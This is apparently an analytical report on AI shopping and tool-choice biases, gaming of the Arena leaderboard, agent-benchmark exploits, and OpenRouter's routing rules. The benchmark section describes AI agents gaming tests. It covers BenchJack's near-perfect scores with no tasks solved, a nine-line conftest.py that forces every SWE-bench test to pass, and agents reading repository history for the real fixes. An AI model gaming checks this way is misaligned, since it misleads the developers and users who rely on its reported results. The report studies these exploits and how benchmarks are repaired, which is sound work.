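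Customers' total utility in the simulation fell when their assistants received a hundred search results instead of three, although the extra results should have helped or at worst made no difference. The drop was 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more unsuitable businesses, and that an early offer from one of those is enough to win. They did not test that explanation separately.

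In this market, fake awards and invented reviews had little effect on Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool. One reason for this resistance may be that assistants in this market could ask for the menu and the price before paying, whereas Wang's models saw only the listing.

### What shopping agents buy

The most detailed measurements come from online shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models a mock store page with eight products in two rows of four and asked for something that would suit a typical person. They generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, such as staplers and toothpaste, and randomly shuffled or altered the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so a difference in choices must be due to these changes rather than to the products.

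The researchers then fitted a model in which each product's chance of being chosen is proportional to $e^{U}$, where $U$ is the sum of the effects of its position, badges, price and reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to $U$, and price contributes $-1.623 \ln(\text{price})$. A place in the top row therefore offsets a price $e^{1.224/1.623} = 2.13$ times as high.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
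|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise offset by moving to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Chance of selection, starting from 10%, with a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The same, with the store's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| The same, with a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Average gain in share from a rewritten description (points) | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much. Replacing the page with a plain text list didn't help much either, so the cause isn't how the models process screenshots.

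Demand was also concentrated. Some products were never chosen, including two brands of stapler, and the favourites depended on the model. Claude picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially and the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A model update could therefore suddenly take away a large part of a seller's sales, even if its product, price and competitors stayed the same.

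For the last line of the table, a second AI model rewrote one product's description after seeing the competing products and every product's sales. It was told not to invent features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the rest had large effects, up to 24 points for a phone cover. Some of the rewrites may help buyers, since a clearer description can give the model relevant information that the old one left out. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, likewise found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted shopping agents' choices. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes Etsy sellers debating how to write for AI.

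The directions of these effects probably carry over to agents choosing agents better than their sizes do. A stapler's listing comes with a price, a rating and thousands of reviews, whereas a tool's listing may have only a name and a paragraph from its provider, which leaves more room for wording and order to affect the choice. But a model can try a second tool if the first returns an error, and a developer can test several tools and settle on one in advance. Neither safeguard would catch a flight search that runs without errors but misses the cheaper seat.

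Concentration does seem to carry over to software. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) recorded in September 2026 which products seven model configurations recommend first, including versions of Fable, Opus, Astra, Grok and Muse. In 28 categories, all seven had the same leader. npm, a long-established tool for installing code packages, came up in all 42 answers in its category but was never the first choice, which was usually its rival pnpm. Many programmers would agree with that choice, so the result isn't evidence of bias by itself, but it does show that a mention may do little for a product that never comes first.

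### When the store and the seller both gain

A store decides the order of its list, and a seller decides the wording of its description. If AI models choosing from the list respond to both, the store and the seller can each profit from the bias they control, at the customer's expense. This is called "vertical tacit collusion" in a 2026 model of the market. It is vertical because the store and the seller are at different levels of the same market, and tacit because they don't need to discuss or agree on it.

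The mechanism is plausible, but the amount of harm depends heavily on the assumed strength of the biases. Suppose a store earns a 5% commission, and two assistants offer seats at €190 and €240. The store makes €2.50 more on the €240 seat. Assume that an unbiased agent would pick that seat by mistake 10% of the time, and that a better place in the list and sales text each multiply the odds of its being picked by some factor.

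| Each bias multiplies the odds by | Neither used | One used | Both used | Extra cost per traveller, one used | Extra cost, both used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 11.8% | 13.8% | €0.88 | €1.90 |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 50% | €7.50 | €20.00 |

With the larger factor, the two biases together cost travellers €20 each, more than the €15 total of their separate effects. The extra €5 comes from the arithmetic of odds, though it looks like a sign of collusion. The pattern reverses if the agent starts out undecided. If it has a 50% chance of choosing the more expensive seat, a factor of 3 raises that chance to 75% with one bias and 90% with both, so the combined harm is less than the sum of the separate harms.

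The measured factors vary widely. For position, they run from about 1 for the leading models in Bansal and colleagues' searches, through 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 on the mock store page, to about 6 for Wang's small models. A simulation could therefore find a serious problem or almost none, depending on which end of this range it was calibrated to. It is also unsafe to measure the biases separately and multiply them, because one can change the effect of another. Wang found that praise multiplied the odds that GPT-5.4-nano would choose a tool by about 5 if the tool was listed first and by about 130 if it was second.

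A store would also face practical limits. The best list position for GPT-4.1 differs from the best one for Claude, so one ordering can't exploit both unless the store can detect which model is choosing and reorder the list to suit. The extra €2.50 also has to be worth the risk that the agent's developer notices the high fares and sends its customers elsewhere.

### Do stronger models choose better?

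More capable models choose better when there is a right answer. Allouah and colleagues offered models a set of identical products in which one was 1% cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25%, compared with about 9% for the newer GPT-4.1. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Wang's two models differed in a similar way, with mini much less likely than nano to choose a tool that couldn't do the job.

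When the listings give no clear answer, progress is harder to find. Praise and first place influenced mini's choices as much as nano's. In Blankenstein and colleagues' tests, larger versions of Qwen3 were less biased than smaller ones, but GPT-4.1 mini was more biased than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo (0.38 against 0.33). In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Allouah and colleagues reported that agents had improved at simple tasks but still had strong position biases, which varied between model versions. A poster on the same research by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and also reports position effects that differ between models. The tendency to accept the first offer was as strong in Sonnet 4.5 as in much weaker models.

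None of these randomised experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, which may well compare units correctly and wait for a second offer. More capable models were also less prone to herding on popularity counts, though companies that keep using small models would see little of this improvement.

Greater capability also can't make up for information missing from the listings. If two travel assistants both say they find low fares, but only one keeps searching for lower ones, a model that sees only their descriptions has to guess between them. Even an unbiased guess gives the thorough assistant no reward for its extra work. To do better, the model would need records of what each assistant had found on past trips, or it would have to send both the same request and compare the fares.

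## Leaderboards

A leaderboard gives competing models or agents the same request and ranks the results by people's votes or automatic checks. A shopping agent can rarely make this comparison.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley called Chatbot Arena and is now a company. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and later votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

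A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each AI model $i$ gets a rating $R_i$, and the probability that visitors prefer model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' ratings. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of comparisons, one with a 100-point lead 64%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. Software searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely.

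A leaderboard can rank two models without comparing them directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumes that quality lies on a single scale. A model that writes excellent code and poor Russian still gets one overall rating, which depends on how many visitors ask for each.

The ratings are also noisy, because they depend on which visitors happened to vote. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the standard deviation of this noise is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, and 6 points after 3,000.

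### The best of 27 variants

A developer can use this noise to get a higher rating without improving its model. Suppose it privately tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each and publishes only the best result. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the published rating will be about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes per variant, it will be 22 points too high.

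Real variants aren't equally good. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest score among 27 variants will be about 42 points above the average after 3,000 votes each. Only 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 reflect a real difference in how much Arena's visitors like the variant.

New votes after release will gradually remove the 4 points but not the 38, so the larger effect of private testing is selection. The developer produces variants, keeps the one visitors prefer and drops the rest. This helps customers to the extent that they want what Arena's visitors want.

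### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and others at universities. They combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected comparisons directly from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models.

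"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 27 private model variants on Arena to Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. It traced one to Reka, a small company, and none to academic laboratories. Arena published a score only for the version that a developer chose to release.

To see how much this could help, the researchers secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Given the margins of error, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models in between, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

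Developers received very unequal amounts of data. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% and Google's 19.2%. Together, that is slightly more than the 38.6% that went to all 124 open-weight and fully open-source models. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons in a day, while the maximum for Reka was 3.3%.

A developer that runs its own model receives every request visitors send to it, which gives the developer some idea of the next month's requests. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena. An AI judge picked the winner of each comparison.

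| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena's requests | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. Some of the gain may reflect a better understanding of what people ask chatbots for, which would help customers too. But the experiment indicates that a developer can improve a model's performance on Arena's requests without improving it elsewhere.

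Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They included 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model's rating reflects the requests users made while it was active, and requests change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would be underrated. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the ranking.

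### Arena's reply

Arena accepted some of the recommendations and disputed most of the findings.

| Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured developers test privately. | The policy had been public since March 2024, and anyone could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. |
| Choosing the best variant can add about 100 points. | The gain is about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. |
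| The same model can get noticeably different scores. | The two scores were within each other's margins of error. |
| Fully open-source models received under 9% of the data. | Open models received 40.9% if one includes open-weight models such as Llama. |
| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112%. | The test used a fixed set of requests and an AI judge, so it says nothing about Arena's human voters. |
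| Some developers' models appear much more often. | Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. |

Arena is right about how much luck contributes. The noise formula above gives about 14 points for the best of 50 equal variants, close to Arena's 11. Singh and colleagues later revised their estimate to about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the revised paper still gives the old figure. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

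That argument proves less than it seems to, because "best" here means best liked by Arena's visitors. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive problem. He argued that if companies can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but one, Arena encourages them to game the ranking, and the public never learns how the other variants did.

The argument over open models is mostly about labels. Singh and colleagues' own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. Arena is right about training data that nobody measured a 112% gain with human voters. However, the 500 requests were a test set that Arena had published, and models' scores on it had closely tracked their Arena ratings.

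### What has changed in the rules

Arena has since changed several rules. In June 2025 it began keeping a public list of retired models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, so that popular models no longer dominate the calculation. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties. In September 2025 Arena added a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in to correct for the luck involved in choosing the best variant.

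Developers can still test multiple model variants on Arena and select among them. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, and Arena shares the results with developers privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a maximum of three variants at a time. The policy reserves at least 20% of comparisons for models that are already public, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

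LMArena's written commitment to openness has weakened. In its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. In the 2026 policy, it promises "a fraction of the data", although its ranking code is public.

### Llama 4

These problems drew the most attention in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. People who tried the model were puzzled because it seemed worse than some lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this was probably because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it released.

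Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model had been customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the site. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, someone asked the ranked version the time, and it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering the question.

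Visitors had selected one variant, and developers who trusted the ranking would have downloaded another. Arena's current rules cover part of this problem. If a model is listed shortly before its public release, its developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also allowed developers to choose a system prompt, but the October version no longer mentions this option.

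### Adjusting for style

Maverick's bullet points and emojis suggest that voters respond to how an answer looks. Arena tries to separate style from substance by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{R_i - R_j}{400} + \beta\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $s$ measures a feature of the answer, such as its length, and $\beta$ is the strength of that feature's effect, estimated from the votes. If two models give equally good answers but one writes longer ones, and visitors choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the ordinary formula puts the wordier model 70 points ahead. The adjusted formula can attribute that lead to length and rate the two models equally, if length has the same effect in other comparisons.

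The adjustment can also remove credit a model deserves. If an answer about flights is longer because it explains the luggage fees, travellers may be right to prefer it, but nobody can tell from the votes whether they chose it for the information or the length. The formula also doesn't correct for anything nobody has measured, such as flattery, which wins votes too.

The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that voters responded to style differently when models answered with web search, and it went back to the ordinary formula for that leaderboard while it studied the difference.

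People also share some of the biases that researchers have found in AI choosers. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. Visitors in these chats tended to prefer the answer on the left, and to prefer a model from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula before it started counting these votes in May.

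It is harder to tell how much voters reward accuracy. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including some in which voters had preferred an answer with invented facts. A high rate of disagreement is expected when two answers are almost equally good, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that amateur votes are unreliable. But if most visitors don't check facts, collecting more votes will only give a more precise measure of which model sounds right.

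### Fake votes and close races

Someone who can recognise a model from its answers can vote for it every time it appears. If a model has 3,000 honest votes split evenly between wins and losses, about 180 fake wins would raise its rating by 20 points. If Arena showed 100 models equally often, each would appear in one comparison in 50, so collecting those 180 wins would take about 9,000 comparisons.

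Arena removes votes from conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model identify itself. These were less than 4% of all votes in July 2025. Since September 2025 it has also discarded votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Neither measure would reliably stop a patient group that recognises a model by its style and votes dishonestly only in comparisons that include it.

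Small differences in rank mean little, even without cheating. Cohere's identical models were ranked several places apart, and a model rated 20 points below another still wins 47% of comparisons between them. An engineer choosing between neighbouring models may well do better to decide on price or speed.

### Leaderboards that score agents on tasks

Many leaderboards for agents use objective tasks, as Harris recommended, and software checks whether the agent succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, and hidden tests check each fix.

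Automatic checks have proved easy to fool. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the work. The paper reports near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, with no tasks solved. The tenth, AgentBench, was partly vulnerable.

An agent can change every SWE-bench Verified test result to a pass by submitting nine lines of code in a file called "conftest.py". This works because the tests run in the same environment as the agent's code, and the testing software automatically loads any file with that name. BenchJack found the reference answers on WebArena, which tests agents on websites.

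Some agents have cheated without being told to, though the existence of an exploit doesn't prove that agents on the leaderboard used it. Wang and colleagues cite the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had found about a quarter of its correct answers by reading the project's history, which contained the real fixes. If it had failed those tasks, it would have scored about 61%.

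*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the same problem on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, by removing the later history and running the tasks again. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32. Other models barely changed, because they hadn't been inspecting the history. Two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 points higher when told to inspect it than when they had no access to the fixes. A flaw like this inflates scores unevenly, favouring the agents most inclined to use it.

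It is sometimes unclear whether an agent that reads a project's history is cheating, since a good programmer would read it too. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks, calls a pass "reward hacking" only if there is evidence that the agent used a specific trick, that it did so intentionally (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that the trick was relevant to the grade. *OWE-Bench* (2026) relies on the commands an agent ran instead of its stated reasoning, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. It publishes the exploit attempts found on its own leaderboard, including failed ones.

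Checks can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the instructions never mentioned. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also recall some of the official fixes or task descriptions from training. An agent near the top of such a ranking may therefore gain places by remembering an answer that it could not have worked out.

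OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks and moved grading to a clean environment that agents can't alter beforehand.

### Do repairs change the order?

Some benchmarks are much easier to repair than others. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent fix the flaws BenchJack had found, then ran BenchJack again. The original tricks almost always stopped working, but on six of the ten benchmarks BenchJack soon found new ones that worked on more than half as many tasks as the originals had. The other four benchmarks already kept agents away from the grading software. After three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld.

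The organisers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, decided to have an AI judge review every successful run. They report that the most common trick is finding solutions online. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges that see one run at a time miss failures that show up only across many runs.

A flawed benchmark can still put agents in roughly the right order. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, but the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). This is the best evidence against dismissing these leaderboards altogether. But faulty tasks affect most agents in similar ways, so the result may not hold for hidden answers, which help only the agents that look for them.

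The same work found that the software around a model can matter more than the defects. Moving an OpenAI model from one agent program to another lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and giving it a larger budget for each task closed the gap. An engineer who picks the top-ranked model and runs it in another program may therefore get quite different results.

The leading agents are often too close to rank. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points if one treats the tasks as a random sample. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 254 submissions to SWE-bench, concluded that the leaderboard can no longer order its top entries, and recommended publishing tiers instead.

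### Ranking agents by real use

In June 2026, Arena launched an agent leaderboard based on signals from real sessions, such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. The leaderboard has no answer key for an agent to find, but a badly chosen signal can still reward the wrong behaviour.

One of Arena's signals measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that got everything right the first time earned no credit, while one that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Another signal measured how quickly agents recovered from failed commands, and it excluded sessions in which no command had failed. Arena replaced both signals in the autumn of 2026. If Arena had kept them, developers could have improved their scores by building agents that made small mistakes and corrected them promptly.

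### What a high place is worth

Developers care about their rank. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, though that doesn't mean payment has influenced any ranking. The revenue is weak evidence that a high rank attracts users, because developers might pay for detailed feedback even if nobody else read the leaderboard.

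There is even less evidence about how rank affects users and funding. Singh and colleagues write that Arena has enormous influence over the media and the industry, and Wang and colleagues write that agent benchmarks guide investment and the choice of models. Neither group estimates how many users or how much funding a higher rank brings. Simply comparing models with different ranks wouldn't show this, because better models tend to get both higher ranks and more users.

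Noise in the ratings makes it possible to test whether rank itself brings a model more attention and funding. When two models are almost equally good, luck largely decides which one comes first. A researcher could collect many such pairs and compare the two models' press coverage, requests and new funding over the following month. If the models in first place consistently gained more, the ranking itself would be the likely cause. The Music Lab experiment found such an effect for songs. The effect should be weaker for AI models, because engineers can run their own tests before choosing one.

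The case of Llama 4 suggests that a high leaderboard rank brings attention quickly and that the attention doesn't always help. Maverick's second place led many people to try it, and they soon noticed that it performed worse than its rank implied, because weak answers in a chat are easy to spot.

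## Routers

Unlike people who tried Llama 4 Maverick, people whose requests go through a router often don't know which model they are judging. The router's rule directly determines which model gets the traffic.

OpenRouter connects developers to more than 400 models. According to OpenRouter, routing involves separate decisions about which model answers and which provider serves that model. Several companies may run the same model on their own computers and charge different prices for it. The travel assistant's engineer could, for example, choose DeepSeek V3.2 and let OpenRouter choose among the companies that host it.

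### One over price squared

Until October 2026, OpenRouter chose providers mainly by price. *Model Fallbacks*, an earlier version of OpenRouter's documentation, gives the default rule in three steps.

1. Put providers that have had significant outages in the last 30 seconds at the back of the queue.
2. Among the cheapest of the others, pick one at random, with chances proportional to one over the square of the price.
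3. If that provider fails, try the rest.

Suppose three stable providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.36, gives shares of about 73%, 18% and 8%. If the $2 provider has just had an outage, the other two split the first attempts 90% to 10%.

This rule determines what a provider should charge. Let $c$ be a small provider's cost of serving a million tokens and $p$ its price. A small provider's price hardly affects the total of all the weights, so its traffic is $k/p^2$, where $k$ depends on total demand and on rivals' prices. Its profit is

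$$\pi(p) = (p-c)\,\frac{k}{p^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 2(p-c)$, so the best price is $p = 2c$ and the best profit is $k/4c$. Halving the cost therefore doubles the profit. A provider that cuts its cost from $1 to 50 cents would lower its price from $2 to $1 and earn half as much per token on four times the traffic.

Bigger providers would charge more, because a provider that already has much of the traffic gains less from a price cut. If total demand is fixed, the most profitable price is 2.25 times cost with ten identical providers and four times cost with three. A router that always chose the cheapest provider would push prices closer to cost, but it would also send that provider all the traffic until it ran out of capacity.

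The formula does not include quality. A provider can halve its costs through better engineering or by serving a worse version of the model. One way to save money is quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. OpenRouter acknowledged that some heavily quantized versions performed worse than the same model elsewhere, and that customers had no quality score to sort by. If customers can't tell the difference, serving a worse version is as profitable as better engineering. The rule resembles Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for tokens, where accuracy collapsed because nothing rewarded it.

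There is little evidence that providers do this on purpose. In *Auto Exacto*, a post on OpenRouter's blog, Oliva (2026) reported that quantization alone had no measurable effect on the quality of tool calls. One provider's 4-bit version beat other providers' 8-bit versions on a science test. Oliva more often traced bad tool calls to faults in the software that extracts the call from the model's text. But fixing such faults costs money too, and under the price rule a provider that fixed them would get no extra traffic.

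The listed price can also understate what customers pay. Oliva occasionally saw a provider use 30% more tokens than the median on the same tasks. If that provider lists a price of $1, its customers pay as much per task as they would with a typical provider listing $1.30, but the old rule would have given it 1.3² = 1.69 times as much traffic.

### Quality tiers for tool calls

In March 2026, OpenRouter changed the rule for requests that include tools, which covers most of what agents do. It began sorting each model's providers into three tiers, updated about every five minutes:

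- **Verified good:** enough data, and nothing abnormal in speed, tool-call errors or benchmark scores.
- **Insufficient data:** too few requests to judge.
- **Deranked:** unusually bad on at least one of those measures.

The router tries the tiers in that order, and within each tier the previous order still applies, including price.

According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, a request counts as an error if any tool call in it is unreadable, names a tool that isn't on the list, or doesn't fit the tool's required format. These checks cover only the form of the call, so if a traveller asks for flights on 12 March and the model searches for 21 March, the call passes. One of the two benchmarks could catch this mistake, because it has agents serve simulated airline customers and then checks the airline's database.

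The tiers seem to have helped. Oliva reported that error rates fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from roughly 8% to about 1%. They fell from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b and by 16% in relative terms for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's score on the airline benchmark also rose from 69% to 74%. These figures compare the old and new rules over about two days, so a change in the mix of requests could explain part of the improvement.

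With tiers, a provider that serves a model badly enough loses most of its tool-call traffic. But it gains nothing by being much better than the threshold, so the most profitable strategy may be to cut costs until quality is just good enough. The position of the threshold therefore matters. In March, OpenRouter compared providers with their current peers, so if all of them had got worse together, none would have stood out. For benchmarks, it now uses a fixed threshold, set two standard deviations below the median score from roughly the first 21 days of testing a model.

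A fixed threshold keeps the standard from falling as providers get worse, but it may be too low from the start. Oliva notes that providers differ most just after a model's release, while they are still fixing their software. If OpenRouter starts testing a model then, the threshold may reflect a period when many providers were serving it badly.

New providers start in the middle tier, behind established ones, even if the newcomers are better. This protects customers from untested services, but newcomers then have to prove themselves on whatever requests reach them.

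### The rule since October 2026

On 28 October 2026, OpenRouter announced that it had rebuilt its default routing rule for all requests. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* lists the new inputs: the price customers pay after discounts for reused text, the speed of the answer, the wait before it starts, how often the provider is out of capacity, how often it fails, and whether its tool calls are well formed. Providers close to the best share most of the traffic. Those far behind still get a little so the router can detect improvement, unless their errors are far worse than everyone else's.

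OpenRouter gives no formula for combining these inputs, so the best price is no longer simply twice the cost. A provider that saves money with slow hardware now loses traffic as a result. But none of the inputs measures whether an ordinary answer is right. If a provider's version of a model gives worse advice about luggage fees but is fast and forms its tool calls correctly, the default rule doesn't penalise it.

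Customers already cared about more than price under the old rule. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) models customers as weighing price, delay and congestion against a provider's perceived value. Fitted to OpenRouter traffic, the model explained about 90% of the variation. It implies that a provider can sometimes raise its price and still gain market share if its service improves enough. Perceived value is inferred from the popularity that price and speed don't explain, so it could reflect good answers or just a familiar name.

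### How a router learns to pick a model

Choosing a model is hard because the router has to predict how well each one would answer a request before seeing any answers. Developers usually train the router on past requests, each with scored answers from several models. The scores can come from an answer key, an AI judge or people's votes. A router trained on votes can pick up the voters' biases, including a preference for bullet points.

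For a request $x$, the router estimates each model's chance of success, $\hat p_i(x)$, and picks the model with the highest value of

$$V\,\hat p_i(x) - c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of using the model and $V$ is what a success is worth. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per answer and a large one 10 cents. On an easy question, they succeed 90% and 95% of the time, so the large model is worth using only if a success is worth more than 9 ÷ 0.05 = 180 cents. On a hard question, where they succeed 30% and 80% of the time, 18 cents is enough. If $V$ is $1, the router sends easy questions to the small model and hard ones to the large model.

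Many routers let customers adjust this trade-off. An earlier version of OpenRouter's Auto Router, powered by NotDiamond, had a setting from 0 (the most capable model) to 10 (the cheapest). The default was 7, which leaned towards saving money.

If a router keeps learning after its release, early luck can mislead it, because it observes only the answers of the models it picks. Suppose a new model succeeds 80% of the time and the current favourite 70%. If the router tries the new model on ten requests, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer succeed. If the router then drops the model, it will never collect the evidence that the model was better. With 100 trial requests, the chance that the new model's success rate falls below 70% is under 1%. Sending every model a small share of requests indefinitely, as OpenRouter now does with most providers, lets the router correct such mistakes.

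### Following other customers' money

In August 2026, OpenRouter tried a new Auto Router, which sorted each request into one of about 30 task types, such as debugging or customer support. It then picked the model in the customer's price range that had received the largest share of spending on that task over the previous seven days. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* compared the default settings of the new and old routers on five benchmarks.

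| Benchmark | Score, new | Score, old | Cost, new | Cost, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 85.2% | 86.6% | $141 | $393 |
| τ³-bench Banking (agents) | 20.6% | 21.0% | $156 | $320 |
| WideSearch (search) | 61.6% | 53.1% | $31 | $32 |
| DSQA (research) | 62.9% | 43.2% | $276 | $147 |
| SWE-Atlas QnA (coding) | 30.4% | 30.4% | $297 | $464 |

The new router was cheaper on four of the five benchmarks and scored much higher on two. This makes it a better product, but doesn't show that spending is a good guide to quality. OpenRouter says that in some areas the old router did worse than modern budget models, so some of the gain may have come from using newer models. A fairer test would give both routers the same models to choose from.

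Spending is most informative when customers choose models for themselves, and a router that follows spending reduces the number who do. Suppose the router handles 20% of spending on some task and sends all of it to the leader, model A. A better model, B, comes out and wins 55% of everyone else's spending. B has 0.8 × 55% = 44% of the total, so A still leads and the router keeps choosing it. B would need more than 62.5% of the other customers' spending to take the lead. OpenRouter could avoid this by leaving the router's own choices out of the count, but it didn't say in its announcement whether it did.

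On 6 November 2026, OpenRouter replaced this short-lived design with a new Auto Router and added one for coding. OpenRouter's *Auto Router* describes a router that weighs task difficulty, benchmark results, live prices and the savings from reusing earlier text, and no longer mentions other customers' spending. This router also decides how much reasoning a model should do and can switch models when an agent gets stuck.

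### The GPT-5 router

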